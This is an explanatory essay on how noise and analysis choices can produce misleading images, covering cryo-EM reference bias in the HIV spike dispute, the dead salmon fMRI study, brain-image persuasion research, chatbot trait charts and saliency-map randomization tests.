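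A real photograph does resemble slightly shifted copies of itself, so the likeness is weaker than in the table. Balanov and colleagues explain why it is still recognizable. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength (its magnitude) and a position (its phase), and the phases largely determine where edges and contours fall. Choosing the best match tends to put the crests of each wave where the reference has them. For white Gaussian noise, Balanov and colleagues prove that the phases of the average converge to those of the reference, with a mean squared error proportional to 1/M. The magnitudes need not converge to the reference's, which is why the result looks like Einstein without being an exact copy. For large images that meet certain conditions, the error in the phase of wave k is approximately

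1 / (4 M |X_k|² log d)

where |X_k| is the strength of that wave in the reference. A wave twice as strong thus has a quarter of the error, so the boldest features of the reference appear first.

A protein turns in three dimensions but the microscope records only a flat projection, which makes the analysis harder. Balanov and colleagues tried a simple case that combines rotations with reflections and found that the convergence of phases does not directly apply, though they still expect some bias. In *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025), the same three researchers extend the analysis to repeated rounds of refinement and suggest that processing the pictures in small batches reduces the risk.

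Real projects also have a selection step that the simplified case leaves out. A program has to find the particles in each large picture, or micrograph, often by searching for patches that resemble a template. If it keeps only the patches of noise that match best, their average can look even more like the template than the average of aligned noise does. The same selection bias would arise in any large collection if someone searched for the best matches to a concept and then averaged them.

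### A hole in the spike

The HIV spike consists of three identical parts, each made of two proteins, gp120 and gp41. The cell makes these two proteins by cutting one long precursor. Vaccine designers want to know the spike's shape because the spike is the only target of antibodies that neutralize the virus. In *Subunit organization of the membrane-bound HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* (2012), Youdong Mao, Joseph Sodroski and colleagues described the uncut precursor as a cage around an empty space, based on a map with a resolution of about 11 ångströms, or 1.1 nanometers. VAX Report's *Understanding How Researchers Visualize the HIV Spike* told lay readers that the spike had a "doughnut hole" and that the cage probably helped HIV evade the immune system. In 2013, Mao and colleagues published a map at about 6 ångströms, which is fine enough to show helices, the coiled stretches in a protein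 chain.

Richard Henderson, a pioneer of the technique at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, responded with an article subtitled "Einstein from noise". The central question was whether the pictures contained any spikes at all. NCCAT (2022), an American training center for microscopists, still teaches the case. Its slides show a picture from Mao's paper and one of Henderson's pictures of beta-galactosidase, an enzyme whose molecules are visible by eye in the ice. NCCAT warns that using a template to pick particles from very noisy pictures is dangerous, because the averages will end up looking like the template.

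Marin van Heel, another veteran of the field, put his objection in the title of his letter, *Finding trimeric HIV-1 envelope glycoproteins in random noise*. The third critic, Sriram Subramaniam, who wrote *Structure of trimeric HIV-1 envelope glycoproteins* (2013), had a rival structure. His group at the National Cancer Institute published it that same October, and it showed three helices in the middle of the spike, where Mao had found a hole. Mao, Luis Castillo-Menendez and Sodroski replied to all three critics in the same journal and maintained that their structures were valid.

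Researchers at the Scripps Research Institute and Weill Cornell Medical College published two more structures that month. Grant reported in *HIV Structural Studies Undermine Prior Work* that all three new papers found similar shapes, and that some scientists wanted Mao's paper retracted. One of the Scripps structures came from X-ray crystallography, which determines a structure from how a crystal scatters X-rays. The agreement is strong evidence because crystallographers do not align thousands of noisy particle pictures to a reference, so they could not have made the error the critics suspected.

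Mao's structure could have differed from the new ones because the proteins were different. The Scripps crystal contained cut spikes, engineered to dissolve in water, while Mao's group had imaged the uncut precursor, so the hole might close when the cell cuts the protein. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *Conformational States of a Soluble, Uncleaved HIV-1 Envelope Trimer*, later examined an uncut spike and found that its closed form was indistinguishable from the cut one at 20 ångströms. That resolution is too coarse to show helices, but the match makes a large difference in overall shape unlikely.

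Even so, a wrong map could have come from badly aligned pictures of real spikes, so it does not prove that the pictures contained no spikes. Someone would have to examine the pictures themselves to find out which happened.

### Splitting the data in half

Mao's group had reported a standard safeguard, the Fourier shell correlation. Researchers divide the particles into two halves, build a map from each, and compare the maps at every level of detail. The correlation is 1 where the maps agree perfectly and 0 where they contain only unrelated noise. A map's stated resolution is the finest detail at which the correlation is still above a chosen threshold, now usually 0.143.

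Comparing the halves is informative only if they are independent from the beginning. If two separate batches of 1,000 noise pictures were aligned to the same reference, as in the table above, their averages would correlate at about 0.91 because alignment makes both resemble the reference. With unrelated references, the correlation would be around zero.

In *Don't blame your thermometer*, a message to the field's mailing list, Steven Ludtke (2013) said this was the error. He wrote that Mao's group claimed to have followed the "gold standard" of independent halves but had used the same detailed reference for both. If that reference had contained nothing finer than 11 ångströms, the halves could not have copied finer detail from it, and their agreement down to 6 ångströms would have been evidence that the detail was real. Ludtke suspected that nobody had filtered the reference strictly enough.

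Microscopists had known for at least 12 years that they should keep the two halves of their data separate, but few did so. Chen and colleagues give two reasons. One was a reasonable worry that half the data would make a less accurate reference. The other was that overfitted noise makes a map look sharper, which impresses colleagues, referees and funders. *Outcome of the First Electron Microscopy Validation Task Force Meeting* (Henderson, Sali and colleagues, 2012) promoted the stricter practice, and Sjors Scheres and Shaoxia Chen showed in the same year that it need not lower the resolution of the final map. Keeping the halves separate has since become routine. *Asymmetric recognition of HIV-1 Envelope trimer by V1V2 loop-targeting antibodies*, for example, cites the gold-standard criterion in passing when it gives the resolution of a spike as 6.2 ångströms.

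Comparing independent halves exposes fine detail that exists only in the noise, but not a mistake that both halves share, such as a starting model with the wrong overall shape or a template that picked the wrong patches. On the mailing list, Pawel Penczek worried that people would treat the method as proof that a structure was beyond reproach, and thought the HIV case illustrated the danger.

### Tilting the sample and scrambling the detail

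A test of a map's overall shape already existed. Henderson, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Tilt-Pair Analysis of Images from a Range of Different Specimens*, photographed the same particles twice, turning the specimen holder by a known angle in between. They then used the map to work out each particle's orientation separately in each picture. If the map is right, the two orientations should differ by that angle around the holder's axis. A wrong map will give more or less arbitrary orientations, so few pairs will show the expected rotation.

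For beta-galactosidase tilted by 10°, 72 of 119 pairs (61%) came within 10° of the expected relation and 101 (85%) within 25°. Henderson and colleagues proposed that a single cluster containing 60% of the particles should give confidence in a structure, a standard their own example only just met. They also found that the actual tilt can differ from the setting. With a large virus, whose orientation they could measure to about 0.2°, a setting of 5° produced a tilt of only 3.8° in one case, because the beam makes the ice move.

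Passing the test shows that a map is broadly right, but gives little evidence about its fine detail. Failing is harder to interpret, because orientations are uncertain by tens of degrees for molecules lighter than about a million daltons, and the HIV spike is much lighter than that. By 2011 only nine earlier studies had published such an analysis, and it never became routine. As maps improved, microscopists could instead check whether the protein's known chain fitted into the map.

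For fine detail, Chen and colleagues offered a null control that works with any software. They take the original particle pictures and replace everything finer than a chosen level with noise of the same strength, then process the altered pictures exactly like the real ones. Any agreement between half-maps beyond that level must come from the processing. If F_t is the correlation for the real pictures and F_n the correlation for the altered ones, the corrected value is

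F_true = (F_t − F_n) / (1 − F_n)

So a correlation of 0.6 with real detail and 0.3 with substituted noise becomes 0.43. On real pictures of beta-galactosidase, overfitting varied greatly with the procedure, and the best procedure showed none.

If Mao's pictures were pure noise, replacing their fine detail with other noise should have made no difference on average. F_t and F_n would have been about equal, the corrected correlation would have been about zero, and the claim of 6 ångströms would have failed. But the substitution leaves the coarse part of each picture unchanged, so a false hole could have survived the test. Chen and colleagues state that their test checks neither the starting model nor whether the final map retains a bias towards it. Standard software now includes a related test that needs less computation. It scrambles the fine detail of the finished half-maps to measure how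 much of their agreement comes from the mask that cuts away the background.

### Releasing the pictures

Ludtke thought only the raw data could resolve the dispute. A public archive had released the first of it two days before he wrote. That release, *HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer micrographs* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2013), contained ten pairs of micrographs, about 0.2% of the 4,683 pairs the team eventually deposited. Ten pairs are enough to look for visible particles, but not to rebuild a map.

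In February 2014 they added 670,023 picked particles, listed as *Low-contrast particle stack for HIV-1 Env gp160 precursor* (2014). Others can use these to repeat the alignment with a different reference. They are less useful for judging the picking, since a critic also needs to see the patches the program rejected. The full set of micrographs followed only in 2015. Subramaniam's group released its micrographs much faster. The archive's entry for its structure, *Pre-fusion structure of trimeric HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein determined by cryo-electron microscopy* (2013), made 3,755 micrographs public a week after the paper appeared.

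The rival structures had shifted opinion long before anyone could reprocess all of Mao's data, so releasing the data did not settle this dispute. But of the four measures, only data release lets critics choose their own tests, including ones nobody had thought of when the paper came out. It depends on someone being willing to do the work, which in this case meant downloading 587 gigabytes.

A critic can sometimes find a problem just by comparing full maps with their half-maps. A reviewer's report posted by Retraction Watch (2024) concerns a different set of maps, whose makers sent a reader the half-maps only after repeated requests. The full maps had more fine-grained noise than the half-maps. Averaging more particles should reduce noise, so the reviewer agreed with the reader that these could not be the halves of the published maps. Since 2022 the public archive of maps has required researchers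 to deposit both half-maps with each new single-particle structure, so readers no longer have to ask for them.

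## Brain scans and whether pictures persuade

Brain imaging has its own famous picture made from noise. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues reported scanning a dead salmon and getting a map with a colored spot inside the fish's skull. Critics of brain scans have also worried that readers find a colored brain convincing whatever the statistics behind it. Psychologists tested this, and the effect they first found has mostly disappeared.

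### How a brain map gets its colors

A functional MRI scanner measures a signal that depends on blood oxygen, and does not record nerve cells firing. It takes this measurement every few seconds in each small block of tissue, called a voxel. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels.

Suppose a volunteer alternately looks at photographs and rests. For each voxel, software works out the curve the signal should follow if that tissue responds to the photographs, rising a few seconds after they appear and falling during the rest. It then estimates how strongly the recorded signal follows the curve and divides by the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate:

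t = estimated response / standard error

The researchers choose a threshold for t, and the software colors the voxels above it on a grey picture of the anatomy. The colors often run from dark red just over the threshold to yellow for the highest values, so they usually show the strength of the statistical evidence, not the amount of brain activity. Voxels below the threshold get no color, so one that barely missed it looks the same as one that did not respond.

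### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) presented a brain scan of a dead salmon in a conference poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. During the scan, they showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They showed the photographs for ten seconds at a time, with twelve seconds of rest in between.

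They then analyzed the scan as if it came from a living volunteer. They set the threshold at t = 3.15, which noise exceeds in about one voxel in a thousand, and colored only groups of at least three voxels. Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 passed, including several in a cluster in the brain cavity.

That is not surprising, because with 8,064 tests at a threshold of one in a thousand, noise alone should push about eight voxels over. If the voxels were independent, the chance that none would pass would be about 1 in 3,000. But neighboring voxels resemble each other, partly because the software blurs the scan to reduce noise. False positives therefore tend to form clumps, which look more like a real finding than scattered dots would.

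Bennett and colleagues tried two standard corrections for the number of tests. One limits the chance of any falsely colored voxel in the map, and the other limits the expected share of colored voxels that are false. Neither left any colored voxels, even after they relaxed the limit from the usual 5% to 25%.

The salmon is a null control. Without correction for multiple comparisons, a map will almost certainly show a colored spot somewhere whether or not the brain responds, so the likelihood ratio of such a spot is close to 1. A spot in a place the researchers named beforehand is much better evidence, because noise would rarely produce one there.

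Correction was not new, and every major software package offered it. But for the version they published in 2010, Bennett and colleagues checked papers from 2008 in five journals and found that only 60% to 75% had used it, depending on the journal. At one conference session, 9 of 42 posters had used it. Many researchers relied instead on a stricter threshold and a minimum cluster size. Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation in which a threshold of p < 0.005 and a minimum of ten voxels still produced clusters from noise almost every time.

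Correction also makes researchers miss some real responses, and Bennett and colleagues suspected that this was why people avoided it. Their study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, which honors research that makes people laugh and then think. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits the study with changing how people think about correction in brain imaging.

A corrected map can still exaggerate the size of an effect. Suppose researchers search the brain for voxels whose activity correlates highly with a personality score, then report the average correlation in those voxels. The average will be too high, because the search favored voxels where noise happened to raise the correlation. A program that selects the micrograph patches that best match a template has the same bias.

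### Seventy teams and one dataset

The spot in the salmon depended on one decision, whether to correct. An analysis of human volunteers involves many more, such as how much to blur the scans, how to remove the effects of head movement and where exactly a brain region ends. In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published a study of how much these choices matter. *fMRI data of mixed gambles* describes the study's data, which came from scanning 108 people while they accepted or refused gambles with a possible gain and a possible loss. Researchers often use this task to study decisions under risk.

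Seventy research teams received the same scans and answered the same nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether amygdala activity increases with the size of the possible loss. Each team analyzed the data in its usual way, and *HCP Multi-Pipeline* notes that no two used the same procedure.

*The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study, lists the share of teams that answered yes to each question. The teams agreed most on four questions. Of the 70 teams, 59 said yes to one of these, and only 4 said yes to each of the other three. On five other questions, between about a fifth and just over a third of the teams said yes. The most divisive question split the teams 26 to 44, so two teams picked at random would disagree about it 47% of the time.

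The teams' maps looked even more different than their answers. Depending on the team and the question, the number of colored voxels ranged from zero to tens of thousands, and the colored areas overlapped very little. But Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that teams with different conclusions often had highly correlated maps before they applied a threshold. A threshold can turn a small difference into a large visible one. If the cutoff is 3.15 and one team gets a t of 3.0 across a region while another gets 3.3, the first map is blank there and the second has a bright patch. Without the threshold, readers would see that the two maps nearly agree.

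A reader normally sees only one map from one team, and can be misled if the team tried several procedures and published the one that worked. On the question that split the teams 26 to 44, a laboratory that tried five of the 70 procedures at random would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one yes, without faking anything. The published map could still pass every correction for the number of voxels, because those corrections do not account for the analyses that the laboratory tried and dropped.

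These teams produced different pictures from the same measurements, whereas radiologists who disagree about a chest film are looking at the same picture. As with Yerushalmy's X-rays, there was no independent answer to compare the pictures with, so the study measures disagreement, not error.

Disagreement on this scale may not be typical of all brain imaging. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports a similar exercise with a method that measures blood oxygen by shining light through the scalp. At least 80% of the 38 teams agreed on five of seven questions about a group of volunteers. Teams agreed more on hypotheses that had stronger support from earlier research, perhaps because well-established effects are easier to detect, or because the teams knew which answer to expect.

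### Do brain images make readers believe more?

Both studies concern maps that mislead because of how researchers made them, but a picture of a brain might also mislead just by being there. McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, tested this possibility on American undergraduates.

In their first experiment, 156 students each read three short articles about invented studies. One article made the bad argument that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with text alone, and rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning in each made sense. The image only repeated information from the text, so its likelihood ratio was 1, and any rise in belief it caused was persuasion.

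Articles with a brain image got the highest ratings, while a bar graph made no difference. The second experiment, with 128 students, compared brain images with contour maps of the same activity, which were also colorful and complex but harder to recognize as a brain. Articles with brain images again got higher ratings. In the third, 108 students read a real BBC article headlined "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", with or without an image, and those who saw the image agreed more that brain imaging can serve as a lie detector.

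The effect sizes were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations, which McCabe and Castel themselves called small to medium. The second result was statistically weak, with a t of 1.85, below the 1.98 needed for significance in a two-sided test with a sample of that size.

Other authors often cited the finding and exaggerated it. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on the effect but could not reproduce it. They then repeated the third experiment, which had produced the largest effect, ten times with a total of 1,971 people. When they pooled their results with the original ones, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the original experiment. Only one of the ten new experiments, with 68 participants, found a significant effect on its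 own.

The design of the first two experiments may explain part of their effect, because each student saw articles with and without a brain image and could compare them. Schweitzer and colleagues reported in 2013 that a brain image raised ratings by about half a standard deviation if people had already seen a version without it, but not if they saw the image first. People seldom get to make this comparison outside a courtroom, where each side may present its own evidence. The comparison can't explain the result of the third experiment, in which each student read only one article, but Michael and colleagues failed to replicate that experiment.

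### Neuroscience in words

Other research concerns words about the brain. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings, some of which contained irrelevant neuroscience. One of these findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that they have trouble taking another person's point of view. A bad one restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. For some readers, the researchers added that brain scans point to circuits in the frontal lobe that are involved in self-knowledge, which does not make either explanation better.

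Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarize the results in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. The extra sentence of neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not among 48 experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying with the neuroscience than without it.

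Michael and colleagues repeated this study too, in five experiments with 797 people, and here the effect held up.

| | Adding a brain image | Adding neuroscience wording to a bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New experiments | 10 | 5 |
| Rating scale | 4 points | 7 points |
| Pooled effect, with the original study | 0.07 points | 0.40 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.14 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
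| Effect as a share of the scale | 2.4% | 6.7% |

The two columns differ in more than whether they tested pictures or words. In the first, people said whether they agreed with a conclusion, and in the second, how satisfying they found an explanation. The article in the first column also mentioned brain scans, so the text may have swayed readers before they got to the picture.

Later work suggests that the difference between these questions matters. A meta-analysis that Väth and colleagues cite pooled 60 experiments from 28 publications and found a mild overall effect of irrelevant neuroscience. The effect was about 0.28 standard deviations when people rated their satisfaction or understanding, but only 0.09 when they said whether they were convinced. Wording also had a larger effect than images. So irrelevant neuroscience seems to make laypeople feel they understand something better, but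 does little to change whether they believe it.

Even the effect of wording is not fully reliable. For years, Väth and colleagues gave the example about knowing facts to students in a university class, 887 in all. The good explanation scored 0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad one's score hardly changed. In their preregistered online study of 430 people, the neuroscience raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise. *Three Preregistered Tests of the Reductive Allure Effect* (2025) tested for a broader version of the effect, in which jargon from a more basic science makes an explanation seem better, and did not find it.

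Readers' existing beliefs may matter more than pictures or wording. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) found that people judged the same neuroscience study sound when its result matched their views and poor when it contradicted them.

Pictures can still persuade. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes experiments in which people judged trivia, such as whether macadamias and peaches belong to the same evolutionary family. They were more likely to call a statement true when it appeared next to a photograph of its subject, such as macadamia nuts, even though the photograph didn't help answer the question. Michael and colleagues speculate that a picture makes a claim feel familiar when viewers can connect the picture to something they know, which most people can't do with a scan of the frontal lobes.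 If they are right, a page of dog photographs should be more persuasive than an abstract diagram of a network.

Leavitt and Morcos warned of the "seductive allure" of visualization in interpretability research, a phrase that Weisberg and colleagues had made famous in the title of their paper on wording. The experiments on brain images give little reason to think that a picture persuades readers just by being there. But the participants were mostly students and members of the public, and the picture they saw repeated the text. Interpretability researchers use pictures as data, and they can draw a false conclusion from a colored spot even if they don't find the colors appealing.

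### Data scientists and their tools

In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use interpretability tools at work. The tools of the time mostly explained models that make predictions from tables of data, with charts of how much each input contributed. The researchers watched 11 data scientists use two popular tools to look for problems in a model, and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

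The data scientists were professionals, but their general familiarity with models did not protect them. This fits the research on neuroscience wording, where the people who resisted it were experts in neuroscience itself. The data scientists also misread the charts, which is a more basic problem than allure and one that a plainer design or better training might fix.

### A chart of a chatbot's traits

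Researchers at the MIT Media Lab have since tested displays of a network's internal activations on ordinary users. Pat Pataranutaporn, who leads the work, called the idea "something like a brain scan for AI" in a 2026 interview for MIT's *3 Questions*.

The first study is Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*. To find a direction for a trait such as empathy, they instructed a small language model to be empathetic and then to be the opposite, and subtracted its average activations in the second case from those in the first. The result is a list of numbers, b. When a user writes instructions for a new chatbot, the model's activations at the end of those instructions form another list, a, and the trait's score is

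s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

This measures how far a extends in the direction of b. A wheel-shaped chart shows scores for eight pairs of opposite traits, with longer wedges for stronger traits.

Eighty people designed a chatbot for emotional support and predicted how strongly it would show each trait. Roughly half then saw the chart, and the rest saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone chatted with their chatbot for ten minutes and answered a questionnaire.

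Afterwards, people who had seen the chart reported more trust in the chatbot, at 5.60 on a seven-point scale against 5.13 (p = 0.042). Pataranutaporn's interviewer described this as a significant increase in trust, but the evidence for it is weak. It was the only one of the questionnaire's ten comparisons with a p-value below 0.05. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. These ten are not independent, so that figure is only a rough guide, but the same problem put a colored spot in the salmon. The chart group had also reported slightly more trust before seeing the chart, and the change in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44).

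The study provides even less evidence on whether the chart helps people predict what a chatbot will do. Before anyone saw a chart, participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that Karny and colleagues could analyze, for example by expecting more honesty and less flattery than the scores indicated. Afterwards, they only rated their own ability to predict unintended behavior, and these ratings did not differ between groups. As with irrelevant neuroscience, people liked the chart more than it changed what they did. They rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, but it did not lead them to revise their instructions more often.

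### Testing predictions directly

A second study measured people's judgments after they had seen the chart. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, recruited 246 people, who each chatted with two chatbots for ten minutes. During the second chat, one group saw no chart, one saw a fixed chart based on the chatbot's instructions, and one saw a chart that changed with every message. After each chat, people rated the chatbot on six traits. Their error was the typical gap between their ratings and the model's internal scores, with both on a scale from −1 to 1:

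error = √[(1/6) Σ (rating − score)²]

Without a chart, the error was around 0.6 to 0.7, and people did slightly worse after talking to the chatbot than before. Both charts reduced the error, by 0.36 standard deviations on average, and the changing chart did better than the fixed one by 0.32.

The charts displayed the same kind of score that Karny and colleagues used as the right answer, so someone who ignored the conversation and copied the chart would do well even if the scores meant nothing. Karny and colleagues reply that people had to judge the whole conversation and so could not simply read off a value. This is true of the fixed chart, but the changing one included a history of each trait, from which a viewer could estimate an average by eye.

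The result therefore matters only if the scores track behavior. To check this, Karny and colleagues had another language model write instructions for each trait at ten levels of intensity, and the scores followed the levels closely (R² of at least 0.90 for every trait). Three people also judged a sample of the instructions and were off by about one level on average. But these checks mostly concern what the instructions asked for, not how the chatbot came across in conversation.

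The two studies' results on trust point in opposite directions. In the second, trust rose over the session among people who saw no chart, but not among those who saw one. Karny and colleagues suggest that the charts kept people from becoming overconfident. They may be right, but a significant change in one group but not in the other does not establish that the groups differ. Their review of earlier work, however, cites a study in which written explanations increased users' trust even when the explanations did not reflect how the model had reached its answer.

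Two participants illustrate the problem with using the scores as the standard. One saw the fixed chart, which indicated slight empathy, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". This matched the internal score, which the participant could not see and which had fallen sharply during the chat. The other saw the changing chart, ignored it and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy because its replies seemed kind. The score was negative after every message, and Karny and colleagues count this as a large error by the participant, but the error could equally be in the score. Finding out would require other people to rate the same conversation without seeing a chart.

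## Saliency maps and the randomization test

A saliency map is supposed to show which pixels mattered to a network's answer. Just as Karny and colleagues had no independent record of how empathetic their chatbot was, people who make saliency maps usually have no correct map to compare theirs with. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues, mostly at Google Brain, got around this by destroying what a network had learned and checking whether its maps changed. They found that the maps from some popular methods hardly changed.

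### From a score to a heat map

An image classifier computes a score for each class, such as "dog", and answers with the class that scores highest. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of one score S with respect to the pixels x:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

For each pixel, a gradient saliency map measures how fast the model's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Researchers often color each pixel by the size of this number and ignore its sign.

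Take a row of four pixels with brightness 1, 1, 3 and 3, and a network with two neurons, A and B:

A = max(0, x₃ − x₂)

B = max(0, x₄ − x₁)

S = 3A − B

Both neurons output 2, so the score is 4. If x₃ rises by 0.1, A rises by 0.1 and the score by 0.3, so the gradient at x₃ is 3. The same calculation for the other pixels gives the full gradient, (1, −3, 3, −1), and the map is brightest over the middle two.

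Gradient maps of real photographs tend to be noisy, and several methods are designed to reduce the noise. One of them, guided backpropagation, works back from the score through the layers and discards any negative influence on the score at each neuron. In the example, B lowers the score, so the guided map leaves out B's pixels and becomes (0, −3, 3, 0).

Grad-CAM uses a late layer instead of the pixels. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters all over the picture, so each filter k produces a coarse grid A_k that shows where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the score's gradient over each grid to get a weight α_k, then combines the grids:

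map = max(0, Σ α_k A_k)

Suppose two grids, (0, 2) and (1, 1), each have one number for the left half of the picture and one for the right. With weights 1.5 and −0.5, their weighted sum is (−0.5, 2.5), and setting the negative value to zero gives the map (0, 2.5). This map highlights the right half but doesn't show where in that half. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this coarse map by the guided map to get finer detail.

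Other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's brightness. In the four-pixel example this gives (1, −3, 9, −3), which adds up to the score of 4. Integrated gradients refines this by averaging the gradient over versions of the picture between a baseline, often all black, and the original. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the picture.

### Destroying what the network learned

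Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced what became the field's standard null control. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer until no learned weights remained, and made a new map at each step. For example, if the output weights in the four-pixel network change from 3 and −1 to −0.5 and 2, the gradient becomes (−2, 0.5, −0.5, 2), and the outer pixels become the brightest. If a method gives the same map before and after the change, it can't be used to find out what the network had learned.

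Another version of the test randomizes the training labels instead of the weights, so a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt". The researchers trained a network on these shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of the training pictures right. It could do this only by memorizing them, and it did no better than chance on new pictures. A map that looks the same for this network and a properly trained one can't explain how pictures relate to labels.

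In their main experiment, Adebayo and colleagues scrambled Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, in 17 steps. They compared maps using the rank correlation between pixel values, with and without their signs; the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches; and a correlation between the directions of edges. As a check, they compared gradient maps with pure noise, and all the measures came out near zero.

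| Method | How it alters the gradient | The map once the weights are random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Not at all | Changes |
| SmoothGrad | Averages over noisy copies | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Uses a late layer | Changes |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiply by the picture | Looks similar, but the signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Drops negative influences | Hardly changes |
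| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by the guided map | Hardly changes |

Adebayo and colleagues judged that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test and that the two guided methods failed. Methods that multiply gradients by the input image were harder to judge. For a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible in the integrated-gradients map after several rounds of randomizing the model's weights. Rank correlation also indicated that the map still resembled the original when signs were ignored, but it fell to zero almost at once when they were included. Even Grad-CAM's pass depended on the measure, because by SSIM its maps stayed about as close to the originals as the guided methods' maps did.

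In the most striking case, they took a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the hand and made guided maps before and after randomizing all its weights. The two maps were nearly indistinguishable. A doctor who saw one might well conclude that the network examines the bones, but the map would look almost the same if the network had never been trained, so the map's likelihood ratio for that conclusion is about 1.

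### Why an outline looks like an explanation

The failing maps resembled the output of an edge detector, an old kind of program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. Adebayo and colleagues showed that a single untrained convolutional layer can produce this effect. Suppose a random filter multiplies the left pixel of each neighboring pair by −2 and the right by 1, keeps only positive results, and adds them up to give the score. On the row 1, 1, 3, 3, the three pairs give 0, 1 and 0. Only the pair that straddles the edge is active, so the gradient of the score is (0, −2, 1, 0), which is nonzero only at the two pixels beside the edge.

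A random filter with two positive weights would be active everywhere and miss the edge, but a network has many filters, so others can detect it. In areas of even brightness, neighboring positions behave alike and the gradient hardly varies, while at an edge the pattern of active neurons changes. Adebayo and colleagues derived this for one layer and only suggested that something similar happens in deeper networks.

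Multiplying the gradient by the image adds the image's structure to the saliency map more directly. If the image is a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is. The digit's shape will therefore appear even if the gradient is random.

People usually judge a saliency map by whether it highlights what they would have looked at. In a photograph of a bird on a plain background, most of the edges belong to the bird, so an edge detector passes this test easily. Adebayo and colleagues describe the danger as confirmation bias.

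### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the problem was the pictures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so correct maps of a trained network and a random one might both highlight it. They made tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups. Guided maps of the trained network highlighted the espresso, while maps of a random network highlighted both photographs.

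So guided backpropagation does respond to training in some cases, although Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps, which is a weakness in a dispute about judging maps by eye. Their finding also doesn't show that the hand X-ray map depended on training, because a method may respond to training on one task and still produce a map on another that would have looked the same without it.

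Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) made two deeper objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. One is that the test gives noisy methods better scores. SSIM depends on how much two patches vary together, and independent noise does not vary together, so a method that drew random dots each time would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which may partly explain why they passed the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) had already suggested that random weights make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier.

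Their other objection is that randomizing from the output backwards preserves much of the network's behavior. If the early layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, randomizing the later layers can't make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should stay dark there. Strong signals from the early layers also tend to stay strong. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if one group of neurons is at least five times as active as another of the same size, random weights will give the less active group more influence on the next neuron at most about 13% of the time. Some networks also have connections that skip layers and carry signals past the randomized part unchanged.

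In a different test, Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map rated highest, one after another, and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients, which shows that its maps pick out regions the network depends on. However, blurring mostly removes edges, so an edge detector might also do well, and the result is hard to interpret without testing one.

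Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the picture before comparing, to remove noise. The gradient methods then did worse, and the gap between the best and worst methods narrowed, though only from about 0.50 to 0.46 on one network. Another version randomizes the whole network and asks how much more complex the map becomes:

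q = (ξ(after) − ξ(before)) / ξ(before)

Here ξ is the entropy of the map's values, which is low if most pixels have similar values and high if the values are spread out. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad by this measure, reversing the 2018 order. But random maps did not always come last, so the new ranking isn't very trustworthy either.

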